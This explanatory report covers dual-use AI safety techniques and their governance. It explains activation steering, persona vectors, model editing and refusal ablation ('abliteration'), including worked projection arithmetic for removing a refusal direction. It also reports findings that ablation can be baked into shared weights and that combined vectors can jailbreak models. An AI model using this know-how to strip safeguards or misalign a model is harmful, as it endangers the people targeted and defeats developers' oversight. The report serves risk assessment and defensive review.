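# When AI safety techniques are used to attack models, and how to govern them

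## What AI safety techniques are and how they become means of attack

AI safety techniques are methods for making AI models behave as their developers intend, and for finding where they don't. Some shape a model during training. Others alter the finished model's internal computations, rewrite small parts of it, or search for inputs that make it misbehave. Many of these methods are dual use, meaning they can be used to protect or to harm. For example, a method that makes a model refuse more dangerous requests can often be used to make it refuse fewer. Attackers can therefore find tools in the published safety literature for misaligning a model, which means changing it, or how it runs, so that it acts against the values or limits its developer trained into it.

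Concern about dual use in AI predates most of these techniques. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) called AI "a dual-use area of technology", asked researchers to let the prospect of misuse influence their priorities, and proposed risk assessment before publication in areas of special concern. They focused on hacking, drones and propaganda, and treated AI safety research separately, as work on unintended harm. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) extended this concern to safety research itself. They call alignment methods, which fit a model's behaviour to human intentions and values, "purpose-agnostic tools" because the methods don't determine whose values are used.

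People use the term "dual use" loosely. A forum post, *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, distinguishes three meanings. Nuclear technology is dual use in the first sense because it can produce either electricity or bombs. In AI safety circles, the term also covers research that advances both alignment and general capability, and research that later technologies, good and bad, will depend on. Using a safety technique to misalign a model is dual use in the first sense, because the same operation can protect or harm.

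### How a model is built, and who can alter it

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are the model's parameters, or weights. The *International AI Safety Report* describes pre-training as a process that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters when the network makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Afterwards the parameters stay fixed unless someone trains the model further or edits it.

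Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text, and they differ from text to text. Researchers treat the activations at one point in the network as a vector, a list of numbers that marks a position in a space of many dimensions. Some directions in that space correspond to recognisable concepts or behaviours, such as truth, humour or the tendency to refuse.

A model learns much of what is in its pre-training data, including dangerous material. In safety training, developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, until it answers ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. The usual method rewards outputs that human raters prefer. This teaches the model to refuse but leaves most of the dangerous knowledge in place. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) describes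 unsafe capabilities as "merely suppressed, not erased". Someone who removes the refusals may therefore not have to teach the model anything.

Companies also add protections outside the model, such as input and output filters and monitoring for abuse. Someone who has the model's parameters can run it without these protections.

Whether an outsider can reach a model's parameters and activations depends on how the developer releases it. Users of a closed model send text to the company's servers and get text back, so they can't steer its activations or edit its parameters. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. As Bengio and colleagues describe, open release lets poorer institutions build on models they could never afford to train, and lets many more people study the models for flaws. But it also makes safeguards easier to remove, and nobody can recall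 the copies. In the same report, published in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

The distinction between open and closed models is less sharp than this suggests. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models, with restrictions. For *Illusory Safety* (2025), the research organisation FAR.AI took the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then offered for fine-tuning and trained them on pairs of harmful questions and answers. A closed model's parameters can also leak. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft, but they doubted that AI data centres could stop the best-resourced attackers.

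### Four techniques and three harms

Activation steering strengthens or weakens a trait in a model by adding a chosen vector to its activations, without changing its parameters. Researchers have used it to make answers more truthful and to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Refusal ablation, or abliteration, stops a model from declining requests by removing its refusal direction, the direction in activation space along which requests it refuses differ from those it answers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in 13 open chat models while studying how refusal works. Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, removed the refusal direction to learn whether a model that fails an authorised security test lacks the skill or is only refusing.

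Model editing changes a few parameters to alter a specific fact or behaviour without retraining the model. Developers can use it to correct errors, update outdated facts or remove dangerous knowledge.

Automated red teaming uses software or AI models to search for inputs or data that make a model misbehave. Developers need the results because training a model to withstand an attack requires examples of that attack.

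These techniques can do three kinds of damage, and researchers have to withhold something different to prevent each one.

One harm comes from removing a model's limits. The altered model answers requests it used to refuse, which endangers whoever the user wants to target. Removing a limit does not add ability, though. When Isaac and Gervais suppressed a single refusal direction in small open-weight models, the average score on legitimate security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50, while the rate of compliance with harmful requests outside the test's scope rose from 0.10 to 0.47. The compliance rates are rough because the suite had only ten such harmful prompts, but the gap is wide. Limiting this harm means withholding the altered model, or whatever makes altering one easy.

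A technique can also change the claims a model presents as true or the goals it favours. Model editing and activation steering can both do this. The user is often the one at risk, and may have no reason to suspect a model that is still polite and still refuses to discuss bombs. *The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion column in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of a steering vector that turns a neutral answer into a pro-Putin one, and argues that better-aligned models may be easier to misalign in this way.

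Unlike the previous techniques, finding a model's failures doesn't change the model. It produces a list of inputs that make the model fail. Some of these are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Anyone can type a jailbreak into a closed model, so keeping the parameters secret doesn't prevent this kind of attack. The risk depends on who can see the list and who has the software to generate another.

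### Three routes to harm

The obvious attackers are outsiders, who may be users, people who download an open-weight model, or thieves. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) points out that anyone who obtains a model's parameters is in roughly the same position as its designers and can use the same methods. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence. It tried to misalign four safety-trained open-weight models with fine-tuning methods that developers use to align them. Some models were harder to misalign than others, but each was vulnerable to at least one method, and on the whole the misaligned models kept most of their general ability.

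Those who control a safety technique can misuse it without breaking into any system. A company that trains a model, or a state that can give that company orders, already has the parameters, the staff and the audience. Ball and Hackemann argue that both companies and states have begun to use alignment methods for censorship and manipulation. Restricting a technique to a few trusted organisations therefore blocks outsiders but does not prevent misuse by those organisations.

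Steering can also make a model less safe by accident. Li and colleagues steered six open models towards traits that have no obvious link with safety. In one of them, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, steering towards "self-awareness" raised the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer from 4% to 42%. This was an extreme case. Most shifts without a jailbreak were under 15 percentage points, and steering towards some other traits made models safer. Li and colleagues explain that a vector pointing partly against the refusal direction weakens refusals, whatever its label. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) treats the same side effect as something better design can reduce. Dunefsky and Cohan report in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) that vectors that push a model towards writing insecure code can also draw harmful answers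 to unrelated questions. These effects can occur without anyone intending harm, so checks on a user's identity and motives would not catch them.

### Who decides, and what they have to ask

Four parties make the decisions. The researcher chooses what to study and what to publish. Arditi and colleagues described their method in full, while Isaac and Gervais published their measurements but withheld the altered models. The laboratory that develops a model decides whether to release its parameters and whether to sell fine-tuning. A model-hosting site such as Hugging Face decides which uploads to host and which to remove. The regulator decides what the other three must do, although Bengio and colleagues note that it is still unclear who should be held responsible for an open-weight model that someone else has modified.

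Researchers come first in this chain, and they tend to give too little thought to how their work could cause harm. Ball and Hackemann cite an analysis of the ethics statements at a leading AI conference in 2020, which found that most authors engaged only superficially and focused on the benefits. Recent papers on steering do mention the risk, usually in a paragraph near the end.

All four parties face the same questions, and it saves work to take them in this order.

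1. **Does the technique work in reverse?** Sometimes reversal takes no more than a minus sign. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) warns that a direction which improves safety "can be applied with the opposite sign". *AmbiSteer* (2026), which steers models that read images towards answers that take account of ambiguity, carries a similar warning that the same mechanism could suppress safety behaviour. Automated red teaming needs no reversing, because its output is already an attack. If the honest answer is no, and accident is not a concern either, the inquiry can stop here.

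2. **Who can use it?** This is a matter of access, cost and skill. Ball and Hackemann compare alignment methods on these terms. Filtering what goes into pre-training demands control of the whole training process, very large computing resources and high expertise. Controls applied while the model runs demand access to the running system and modest skill, though their effect is shallow. It also helps to ask whether anyone else would want the technique, and for what, which is where *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* advises researchers to begin.

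3. **What does it add?** The term for this is uplift: what a person can do with the method beyond what they could do without it. A tenth way to remove refusals from a model that has already lost them adds little. For model releases, Bengio and colleagues discuss the same idea as marginal risk, with the caution that a run of small increases, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

4. **Can defenders respond?** Often they can, at a price. Zhang and colleagues managed to realign some of their misaligned models, with a loss of general ability in certain cases, and found that repeated rounds of attack and repair made both jobs harder. Realignment helps a company that is about to deploy a model from a source it does not trust. It is no help against an attacker who runs a private copy and likes it as it is.

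5. **Can anyone undo the release?** A company can switch off a service or change a filter for every user at once. A hosting site can delete a file, which puts off casual users, but determined ones will find another copy. Published methods are as hard to withdraw as downloaded parameters. The answer here sets how sure the decider has to be of the other four.

Asteroid deflection raised the same problem decades earlier, in a simpler form. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, argued that technology able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, a problem now known as the deflection dilemma. The people they feared correspond closely to the three routes: tyrants who control a state's technology, fanatics who get hold of it, and technicians "incompetent or insufficiently vigilant" at the controls. They also asked whether the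 protective technology creates a worse danger than the one it removes, and the same question applies to refusal ablation and automated red teaming. Not everyone shares their alarm, as Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* shows. The comparison is weakest on timing, because Sagan and Ostro could advise waiting until astronomers found a threatening object, probably decades ahead, whereas the models that safety techniques are meant to protect are already in use.

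## Checking whether a technique works in reverse: activation steering

Activation steering is a good technique to check first, because its protective and harmful uses can differ by a single minus sign.

### How a steering vector works

A developer who wants a more honest model first collects pairs of examples that give an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question. The developer runs the model on both examples and records the activations at the same point in the network. For each pair, the developer subtracts the dishonest activations from the honest ones. The average of these differences is the steering vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces the method to a 2023 experiment that used a single pair, "Love" minus "Hate". Researchers now usually average over hundreds of pairs so that the peculiarities of any one pair cancel out.

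While the model answers, the software adds the vector to its activations. Li and colleagues write the operation in this form:

h′ = h + m·v

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and m is a multiplier that the user chooses. The size of m sets the strength of the steering and its sign sets the direction.

Suppose a model had two activations instead of thousands. The first rises with honesty and the second with the tendency to refuse. On one question, the honest answer produces activations of (3, 1) and the dishonest answer (1, 2), a difference of (2, −1). On another, the honest answer produces (4, 5) and the dishonest answer (0, 4), a difference of (4, 1). Averaging the two differences gives v = (3, 0), because the changes in refusal, −1 and 1, cancel out.

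A new question now puts the model at (2, 3). Suppose also that the chance of an honest answer is 1/(1 + e^(2−x)), where x is the first number. Steering then has these effects:

| Multiplier m | Activations after steering | Chance of an honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | (5, 3) | 95% |
| +0.5 | (3.5, 3) | 82% |
| 0 | (2, 3) | 50% |
| −1 | (−1, 3) | 5% |

The second number stays at 3 throughout, so the dishonest version refuses exactly as often as the honest one, and testing only its refusals would not reveal the dishonesty.

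Experiments on real models confirm that steering can work in both directions. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that steering can make a model refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They steered single features in four open-weight models, inducing misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returning misaligned models almost to normal.

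Steering in the two directions rarely has exactly opposite effects, though. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, towards 50 behaviours. As they increased the strength, the trait grew, peaked and then faded, while the text became less coherent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes, in reviewing earlier work, that steering shifts the model's behaviour the wrong way on some inputs. The fact that a vector can be subtracted as well as added is therefore a reason to suspect that a technique works in reverse, but only a measurement can confirm it.

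### The alignment paradox

Robert West and Roland Aydin drew a much broader conclusion from this symmetry in *The AI Alignment Paradox*: better-aligned models may be easier to misalign. Their argument has four steps:

1. Alignment training teaches a model to distinguish good behaviour from bad, by its developer's standards.
2. As training sharpens this distinction, the model represents it more separately from everything else, such as topic, style and skill.
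3. A steering vector built from good and bad examples then captures the distinction more accurately, with less of anything else mixed in.
4. An attacker can therefore reverse the model's behaviour along this one line and leave its abilities intact.

A model's good and bad states are like two clouds of points. In a strongly aligned model, the clouds are far apart, and a fixed shift moves a point from one to the other. In a weakly aligned model, the clouds overlap, so the same shift may change nothing. West and Aydin presented this as an opinion and asked other researchers to test it.

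The first step roughly describes the purpose of alignment training. The second has some experimental support, although the best of it concerns parameters rather than activations. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the parameters that a model needs to produce harmful answers, and set them to zero. Removing at most about 0.001% of all parameters sharply reduced harmful answers, even under jailbreaks, and reduced general ability only slightly. This worked better in aligned models than in their unaligned counterparts. They also examined OLMo 3 7B at successive stages of training, and a separation that didn't depend on refusals appeared only when the model began learning to prefer aligned answers over misaligned ones.

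Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found a similar pattern in activations. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, introducing safety-oriented data at the start of pre-training or after 20% or 60% of it. The earlier they introduced the data, the more cleanly a simple classifier could tell safe text from harmful text from the model's activations.

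The main evidence for the third step comes from Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They divided the squared distance between the average "good" and "bad" activations by the scatter within the two groups. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated strongly with how well steering worked (r = 0.76). In artificial data where they knew the true direction, it also tracked how closely the steering vector matched that direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) had already reported that behaviours with well-separated activations are easier to steer.

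Bas and Novak found no such relationship (r = −0.045). The results may be compatible, because Bas and Novak measured the gap between the groups without allowing for scatter, and they scored free text where Bhattarai and Alhanai used multiple-choice answers. A larger problem is that these correlations mostly compare different behaviours within the same model, whereas the paradox is about the same model before and after better alignment. A behaviour that is easy to separate may be easy to steer for reasons unrelated to alignment training.

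The fourth step is the weakest. In Bas and Novak's experiments, steering cut the average coherence score to 49 out of 100, against about 88 for prompting the model to play the part. That average includes very strong steering. Gentler steering does much less damage, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites a loss of only a couple of percentage points on a general knowledge test. Still, the attacker may gain little over prompting. For misaligned traits such as deception and manipulation, steering scored 71 on average and prompting scored 69. Hallucination was an exception, where steering scored more than 60 points higher.

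*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) comes closest to testing the argument as a whole. It took a refusal vector from an early version of each model, trained the model further with several safety methods, and then applied the old vector at different strengths. Across four model families, the vector still worked after every method but one. Safety training therefore tends to leave a model steerable, but the paradox predicts that it should make steering easier.

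Safety training can also hinder attackers. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes an open-weight model that refused to write the "evil" examples needed to build a vector. A vector from a less restricted variant worked on the original model, although refusals sometimes reappeared in its written reasoning. The refusal to write examples was therefore an obstacle only if nobody had made such a variant.

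Researchers could test the paradox on a given model by building a new vector at several stages of alignment training and measuring how much harmful behaviour an attacker gets for a given loss of coherence. If that amount stays level or falls as alignment improves, the paradox is wrong for that model. *Anatomy of Post-Training* points out that an old vector can stop working merely because the direction has rotated, so each stage needs its own. Until someone runs this experiment, the paradox is a plausible hypothesis, but too uncertain to justify withholding alignment research in general.

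*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) proposes building values into the training data from the beginning, so that they become much harder to separate from knowledge and skills. Sam and colleagues found that early safety data made safe and harmful text easier to separate, which gives some reason to doubt that this would work. However, the two proposals differ, and separating kinds of text is not the same as separating values from skills.

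### Whether separation also helps defenders

If a direction in a model's activations corresponds to a bad trait, an attacker can steer the model along it, and a developer can measure how far the model has moved along it without waiting for a harmful answer. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature that was active in every emergently misaligned model examined. The feature's activity sometimes showed that training was making a model misaligned before tests of the model's answers did. Steering towards the feature increased misalignment, and steering away reduced it.

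Orgad and colleagues also found that after they removed the parameters for producing harmful answers, their models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks, a combination that content moderation systems need. However, fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers.

Separation therefore favours the defender when the model is closed. Someone running an open-weight model can steer it and leave the monitor out.

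### Persona vectors: one vector with three uses

In 2025 Anthropic published research by Chen, Arditi and colleagues on persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. In *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), Grant, Gillioz and colleagues describe and replicate the method. They prompt a model to answer questions in an evil persona and then in a benign one, use a second model to discard answers that don't fit, and subtract the average benign activations from the average evil ones.

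The resulting vector can detect the trait, because activations that lie further along it indicate more of the trait. In a finished model, adding the vector induces the trait and subtracting it suppresses the trait.

The third use is prevention. A developer sometimes has to fine-tune a model on data that may teach it a bad trait. In preventative steering, the developer adds the "evil" vector during this training, rather than subtracting it, and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the parameters less to produce it. Grant and colleagues measured how training pushed on the activations and found that the added vector reversed the push towards evil. They showed that this reversal contributes to the protection but doesn't fully explain it.

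They tested prevention on Qwen2.5 7B, another small open-weight model, and had a language model score its answers for evil from 0 to 100. Fine-tuning on strongly evil data gave a score of 91.7 without protection and 33.3 with it. On milder data, protection lowered the score from 34.3 to 1.3. A random vector of the same length barely helped. Prevention also partly blocked a harmless habit. When the evil answers in the training data were all in capital letters, an unprotected model wrote 99% of its text in capitals, but a protected one wrote only 51%.

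Adding the "evil" vector to a model during training protects it, but adding the same vector to the finished model corrupts it. This matters for publication decisions because a laboratory that shares the vector to help others fine-tune safely also shares the means of making that model evil.

Preventative steering can affect refusals too. Chen and Arditi had recommended it because models kept their scores on a general knowledge test. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked whether models also kept their safety, using three models and three safety tests. Safety improved with the hallucination vector. On one test, the share of successful attacks on Qwen2.5 7B fell from 72% to 4%. Much of this improvement may have come from undoing damage by the hallucination data, which seemed to have weakened refusals. With the sycophancy vector,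 the results were mixed. On Qwen2.5 14B, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one test, while another test showed a small improvement and the third showed no overall change. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small shifts may be noise. General knowledge scores barely moved throughout, so a developer who checked only those would have missed every change in safety.

### When steering weakens safety by accident

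Steering a model in a random direction can accidentally make it comply with harmful requests. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They added random vectors to the activations, gave the models 100 harmful requests in ten categories, and had another language model judge the answers, counting incoherent ones as safe. Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests. In the version presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, random steering raised compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model. The first version reported 2% to 27%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its existence.

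Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many parts, each of which tends to stand for one recognisable concept. In the later version, these features did about as much damage as random vectors. Some of the most harmful had innocent labels such as "brand identity". No feature broke refusal on even half of the requests, and one that worked on one request often failed on another. A reviewer therefore can't clear a vector by reading its label or trying a handful of prompts. The researchers also found that an attacker could combine several vectors that happened to break refusal into one that worked on many new requests.

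Steering for ordinary commercial purposes carries the same risk. *Steering Externalities* (2026) examined vectors meant to make Llama and Gemma models more compliant or have them answer in JSON, a standard data format. The vectors came from harmless data, but they weakened refusals and made jailbreaks more effective. Attacks that adapted to the model succeeded up to 99% of the time. *SteeringSafety*, a set of tests applied to three small models, found side effects beyond refusal. For example, steering against hallucination shifted some models' political leanings to the right and others' to the left.

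The overlap with refusal that Li and colleagues identified explains part of this. In five of their six models, it predicted how much a vector helped or hindered one common type of jailbreak, with correlations of about −0.9. The smallest model showed no such pattern. In the toy example, if the honest answers had happened to involve less refusing, the average difference might have been (3, −2). Adding that vector would make the model more honest but lower its refusal number from 3 to 1. Setting the −2 to zero would remove this side effect. Li and colleagues did the equivalent in real models, with some success. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* finds that the part of a vector that damages safety contributes little to the vector's intended effect.

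Overlap with the refusal direction can't fully explain why steering weakens refusals. Random vectors also weakened them, and in a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost always nearly at right angles to any given direction. Removing the overlap is worth doing, but it doesn't replace testing the steered model.

### Who is able to steer a model

Steering requires changing a model's activations while it runs, which users of a closed model normally can't do. A published vector wouldn't fit a closed model anyway, because researchers build each vector from a particular model's activations. For people who run open-weight models, steering takes little additional work. Bas and Novak built each of their vectors from 200 examples, with no retraining.

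Some companies sell steering as a service, which lets customers steer a model without access to its parameters. Korznikov and colleagues used a public service from Goodfire that let customers adjust labelled features in Llama 3.1 8B. When they steered with the "brand identity" feature at the service's default settings, the model answered harmful requests. Their combined vector also needed no access to parameters, only the ability to steer the model and read its answers. A company that offers steering should therefore treat access to it as a safety-relevant permission, much like access to fine-tuning. It can also limit the steering strength or withdraw a feature.

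Limiting access to activations stops steering but not other attacks. West and Aydin describe jailbreaks and an attack in which a second model, without access to the first model's internals, rewrites its answers to fit opposing values.

### The sign-flip check

A reviewer can find out whether a steering method works in reverse by flipping the sign and measuring the result. The check needs a model whose activations the reviewer can change, ideally the one the method is meant for, and it has five parts:

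1. Measure the target trait with no steering and at several strengths in both directions. A single strength can mislead, because the effect may peak and then fade.
2. At each strength, measure how often the model answers harmful requests. Use more than one safety test, since Tang and colleagues' tests disagreed, and include a simple jailbreak. With one, Li and colleagues often saw increases of more than 30 percentage points.
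3. Measure coherence and general ability. A model that turns dishonest but can no longer write a sensible paragraph is of little use to an attacker.
4. Repeat the measurements with random vectors of the same length. If they do as much damage, the weakness lies mainly in the model, and withholding this particular vector would achieve little.
5. If the method adds a vector during training, add the same vector to the finished model as well. Preventative steering would look harmless without this step.

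If one direction produces much more of the bad trait and the text stays coherent, the method works in reverse, and the reviewer should then ask who could use it and what it would add. If harmful answers increase in the intended direction, the developer has a safety problem to fix before deployment, even if no outsider can steer the model. If nothing changes, the result applies only to the models, strengths and tests the reviewer tried. The reviewer can publish the scores from all five parts without publishing the vector.

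## Removing a model's refusals

Refusal ablation began as scientific research. Chat models decline many kinds of requests in much the same words, and in 2024 Arditi and colleagues investigated what inside a model produces this behaviour. Their finding was so simple that hobbyists soon turned it into a common way to strip safeguards from open-weight models.

### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the refusal direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, much as a developer builds a steering vector.

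They then gave each model 100 new harmful instructions. The unaltered models refused nearly all of them. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from the activations, most of the refusals disappeared and the models wrote unsafe answers. The researchers also added the direction while the models handled 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, a Gemma model replied that it couldn't help because yoga might be dangerous. This second result shows that the direction can cause refusal and doesn't merely accompany it.

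Removing a direction is a projection, which takes one line to write:

h′ = h − (h·r)r

Here h is the original activation, r is the refusal direction scaled to a length of 1, and h·r is the amount of h that lies along r. Suppose again that a model has only two activations. Harmful requests produce (2, 11) and harmless ones produce (−4, 3). The difference is (6, 8), which has a length of 10, so r = (0.6, 0.8). For a harmful request, h·r = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 11 = 10. Subtracting 10 times r from (2, 11) leaves (−4, 3), the same activations as a harmless request. For a harmless request, h·r is 0, so the subtraction has no effect. Adding (6, 8) to a harmless request's activations changes them to (2, 11), and the model refuses.

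A real model has thousands of activations, and projecting out the refusal direction leaves nearly everything else about the request intact, including its topic, so the model can still answer. Unlike steering, which adds a fixed vector, ablation subtracts however much of the refusal direction is present.

Arditi and colleagues showed that a change to the model's parameters has the same effect as removing the direction while the model runs. So one person can alter a model and share the file, and whoever downloads it needs no special software or knowledge. Unlike earlier attacks that relied on fine-tuning, the method needs no further training and no examples of harmful answers.

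It worked better on some models than on others. On a separate test of 159 harmful requests, the altered Qwen models complied with 78% to 84%. Altered Llama 2 models complied with only 4% to 23% when run with their developer's standing safety instructions. They complied with 61% to 80% without those instructions, which someone with a private copy has no reason to keep.

The researchers published the method in full and presented it as evidence of how weak the safeguards on open models were. The work also had protective value because it helped explain how one kind of jailbreak suppresses refusal. They judged that a successful attack on the chat assistants of 2024 would do modest harm, but warned that the harm could grow dramatically once models could act in the world. The paper's value as a precedent for full disclosure is therefore limited by its date.

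### One direction or several

A model may refuse a request that is dangerous, too vague to answer, or beyond its abilities. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts that called for different kinds of refusal, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the Gemma model, the directions clearly differed. Most pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to 0, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles.

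However, adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect. As the researchers increased the strength, the models refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones. Only the style of refusal varied, with one direction making the models talk about policy and another making them ask for missing details.

Removing the safety direction was more selective. The models almost stopped refusing on safety grounds, but they still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were vague, beyond their abilities, or addressed to them as if they were human.

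*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews studies that found refusal spread over several dimensions. In one, removing several directions worked better than removing one, but in another, a single direction was enough to steer safety refusals. Young concludes that even when a model represents refusal in several dimensions, an attacker may not have to remove them all. The number of dimensions matters more to defenders than to attackers, because a safeguard that protects one direction may fail against a method that doesn't use it.

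### Whether newer models resist removal

The developer of one removal tool reported that refusals were easy to remove from older models, but that removing a direction was often not enough for the latest ones. Those models required a newer method, which adjusts the parameters by optimisation instead of searching for a direction. This is roughly what one would expect if safety training improves with each generation.

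In November 2026 Young published an independent test of five pairs of models, each consisting of an older release and one from the same family that came out 9 to 23 months later. Young altered every model with three or four direction-based methods and the optimisation-based one, allowing each the same search budget. An automatic judge then counted how many of 972 harmful prompts each model still refused. The table gives the change from the older release to the newer one in percentage points, so a positive number means the newer model refused more.

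| Pair | Unaltered models | After direction-based removal (average) | After optimisation-based removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, large | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen, small | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Removal had not become uniformly harder. The OLMo pair fits the tool developer's account well, but the large Qwen pair is evidence against it. Some of these differences are probably chance. When Young repeated the work on the small Qwen pair with a different random starting point, the 14-point rise after optimisation-based removal disappeared. Of all the raw changes after removal, only OLMo's 37-point rise was distinguishable from noise under both of Young's estimates.

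The choice of prompts also affected the results. After direction-based removal, the newer Gemma refused more often overall than the older one, but only because of 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. On the 772 prompts from public collections, it refused less often.

A determined person could also remove more of a model's refusals than Young did on a fixed budget. Young tested eight altered models that other people had published, and four of them refused less than Young's best version of the same original. The public version of the newest Qwen model refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for Young's best. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a model's refusals will survive because the model is recent or passed a single test. It needs to try several methods and several sets of prompts on the model it plans to release.

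Young published most of the altered models but kept their answers to the harmful prompts private. Isaac and Gervais withheld their altered models, which gave more protection, because anyone with the models can generate the answers again.

### What removal costs

People who share these models often say the change removes refusals and leaves everything else intact. General knowledge does survive fairly well. *What does abliteration actually cost*, a forum post, examined an altered version of Qwen3.5 27B with about 216,000 downloads. The alteration lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, only from 84.4% to 83.8%.

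The altered model lost more on TruthfulQA, which asks questions whose popular answer is wrong, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. Its score fell by 5.8 points on one form of the test and 6.9 on another. The model's maker had called the alteration crude, and the post predicted that poor workmanship caused about three quarters of the loss. A follow-up post, *I bet abliteration's cost was sloppy implementation*, tested this by altering the same original model more carefully. The new version refused none of 39 test prompts, compared with seven for the downloaded version, but recovered less than one point of the lost truthfulness.

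The author's explanation is that the caution behind refusals also helps a model reject popular falsehoods. If so, removing refusals will make a model somewhat less truthful, however skilfully it is done. The experiment covered one model, and its loss was at or above the top of the 1 to 5.4 point range that Arditi and colleagues had reported for their models.

Young's tests covered knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and writing code. Across 42 altered models, the average score changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Individual scores can fall by more than the average, and one altered OLMo model dropped 13 points on a coding test.

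Tests of ability may also miss changes in how a model makes decisions. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) collected 21,600 predictions from two models and their altered versions about whether shares in 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks. The original models never refused the task, so any difference between the versions was a side effect of removing refusals.

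Given the same evidence, the altered Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Both also used fewer words of doubt when they had to criticise their own predictions. Stated confidence fell very slightly in Gemma and rose by 0.11 in Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1. No version showed any skill at predicting the market.

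The shift towards optimism is the firmest of these findings, because Fafuła registered that prediction in advance. The others are exploratory, and both altered models came from the same maker. A business that uses an altered model as an agent may get different judgement as well as fewer refusals. It should also check the files that come with the model, because Fafuła had to discard an early run after one download included an outdated formatting file that garbled the model's instructions.

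A model that complies with a harmful request may still lack the ability to carry it out, as Isaac and Gervais's security tests showed. Young cites a study of altered coding models that agreed to insert security flaws into software, but whose success rate was limited by their size. In Young's own tests, when the larger altered models did not refuse, a second automatic judge classified about 75% of their answers as harmful. The rest may have been evasive, mistaken or harmless. A compliance rate therefore overstates what an attacker gets, although the difference will matter less as the original models become more capable.

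### How far altered models have spread

Models without refusals existed before refusal ablation. *What does abliteration actually cost* recounts that a developer released one on Hugging Face in 2023 after fine-tuning it on data with the refusals removed. In 2024, one team used fine-tuning to remove most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Refusal ablation made removing refusals even simpler. Enthusiasts packaged it as free software, and Young describes tools that now automate the whole process on a single graphics processor.

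Counts of altered models differ. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) identified 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face by searching names, tags and descriptions for words suggesting that a model had been altered. In July 2026, the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to Stokel-Walker's article in Transformer, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026).

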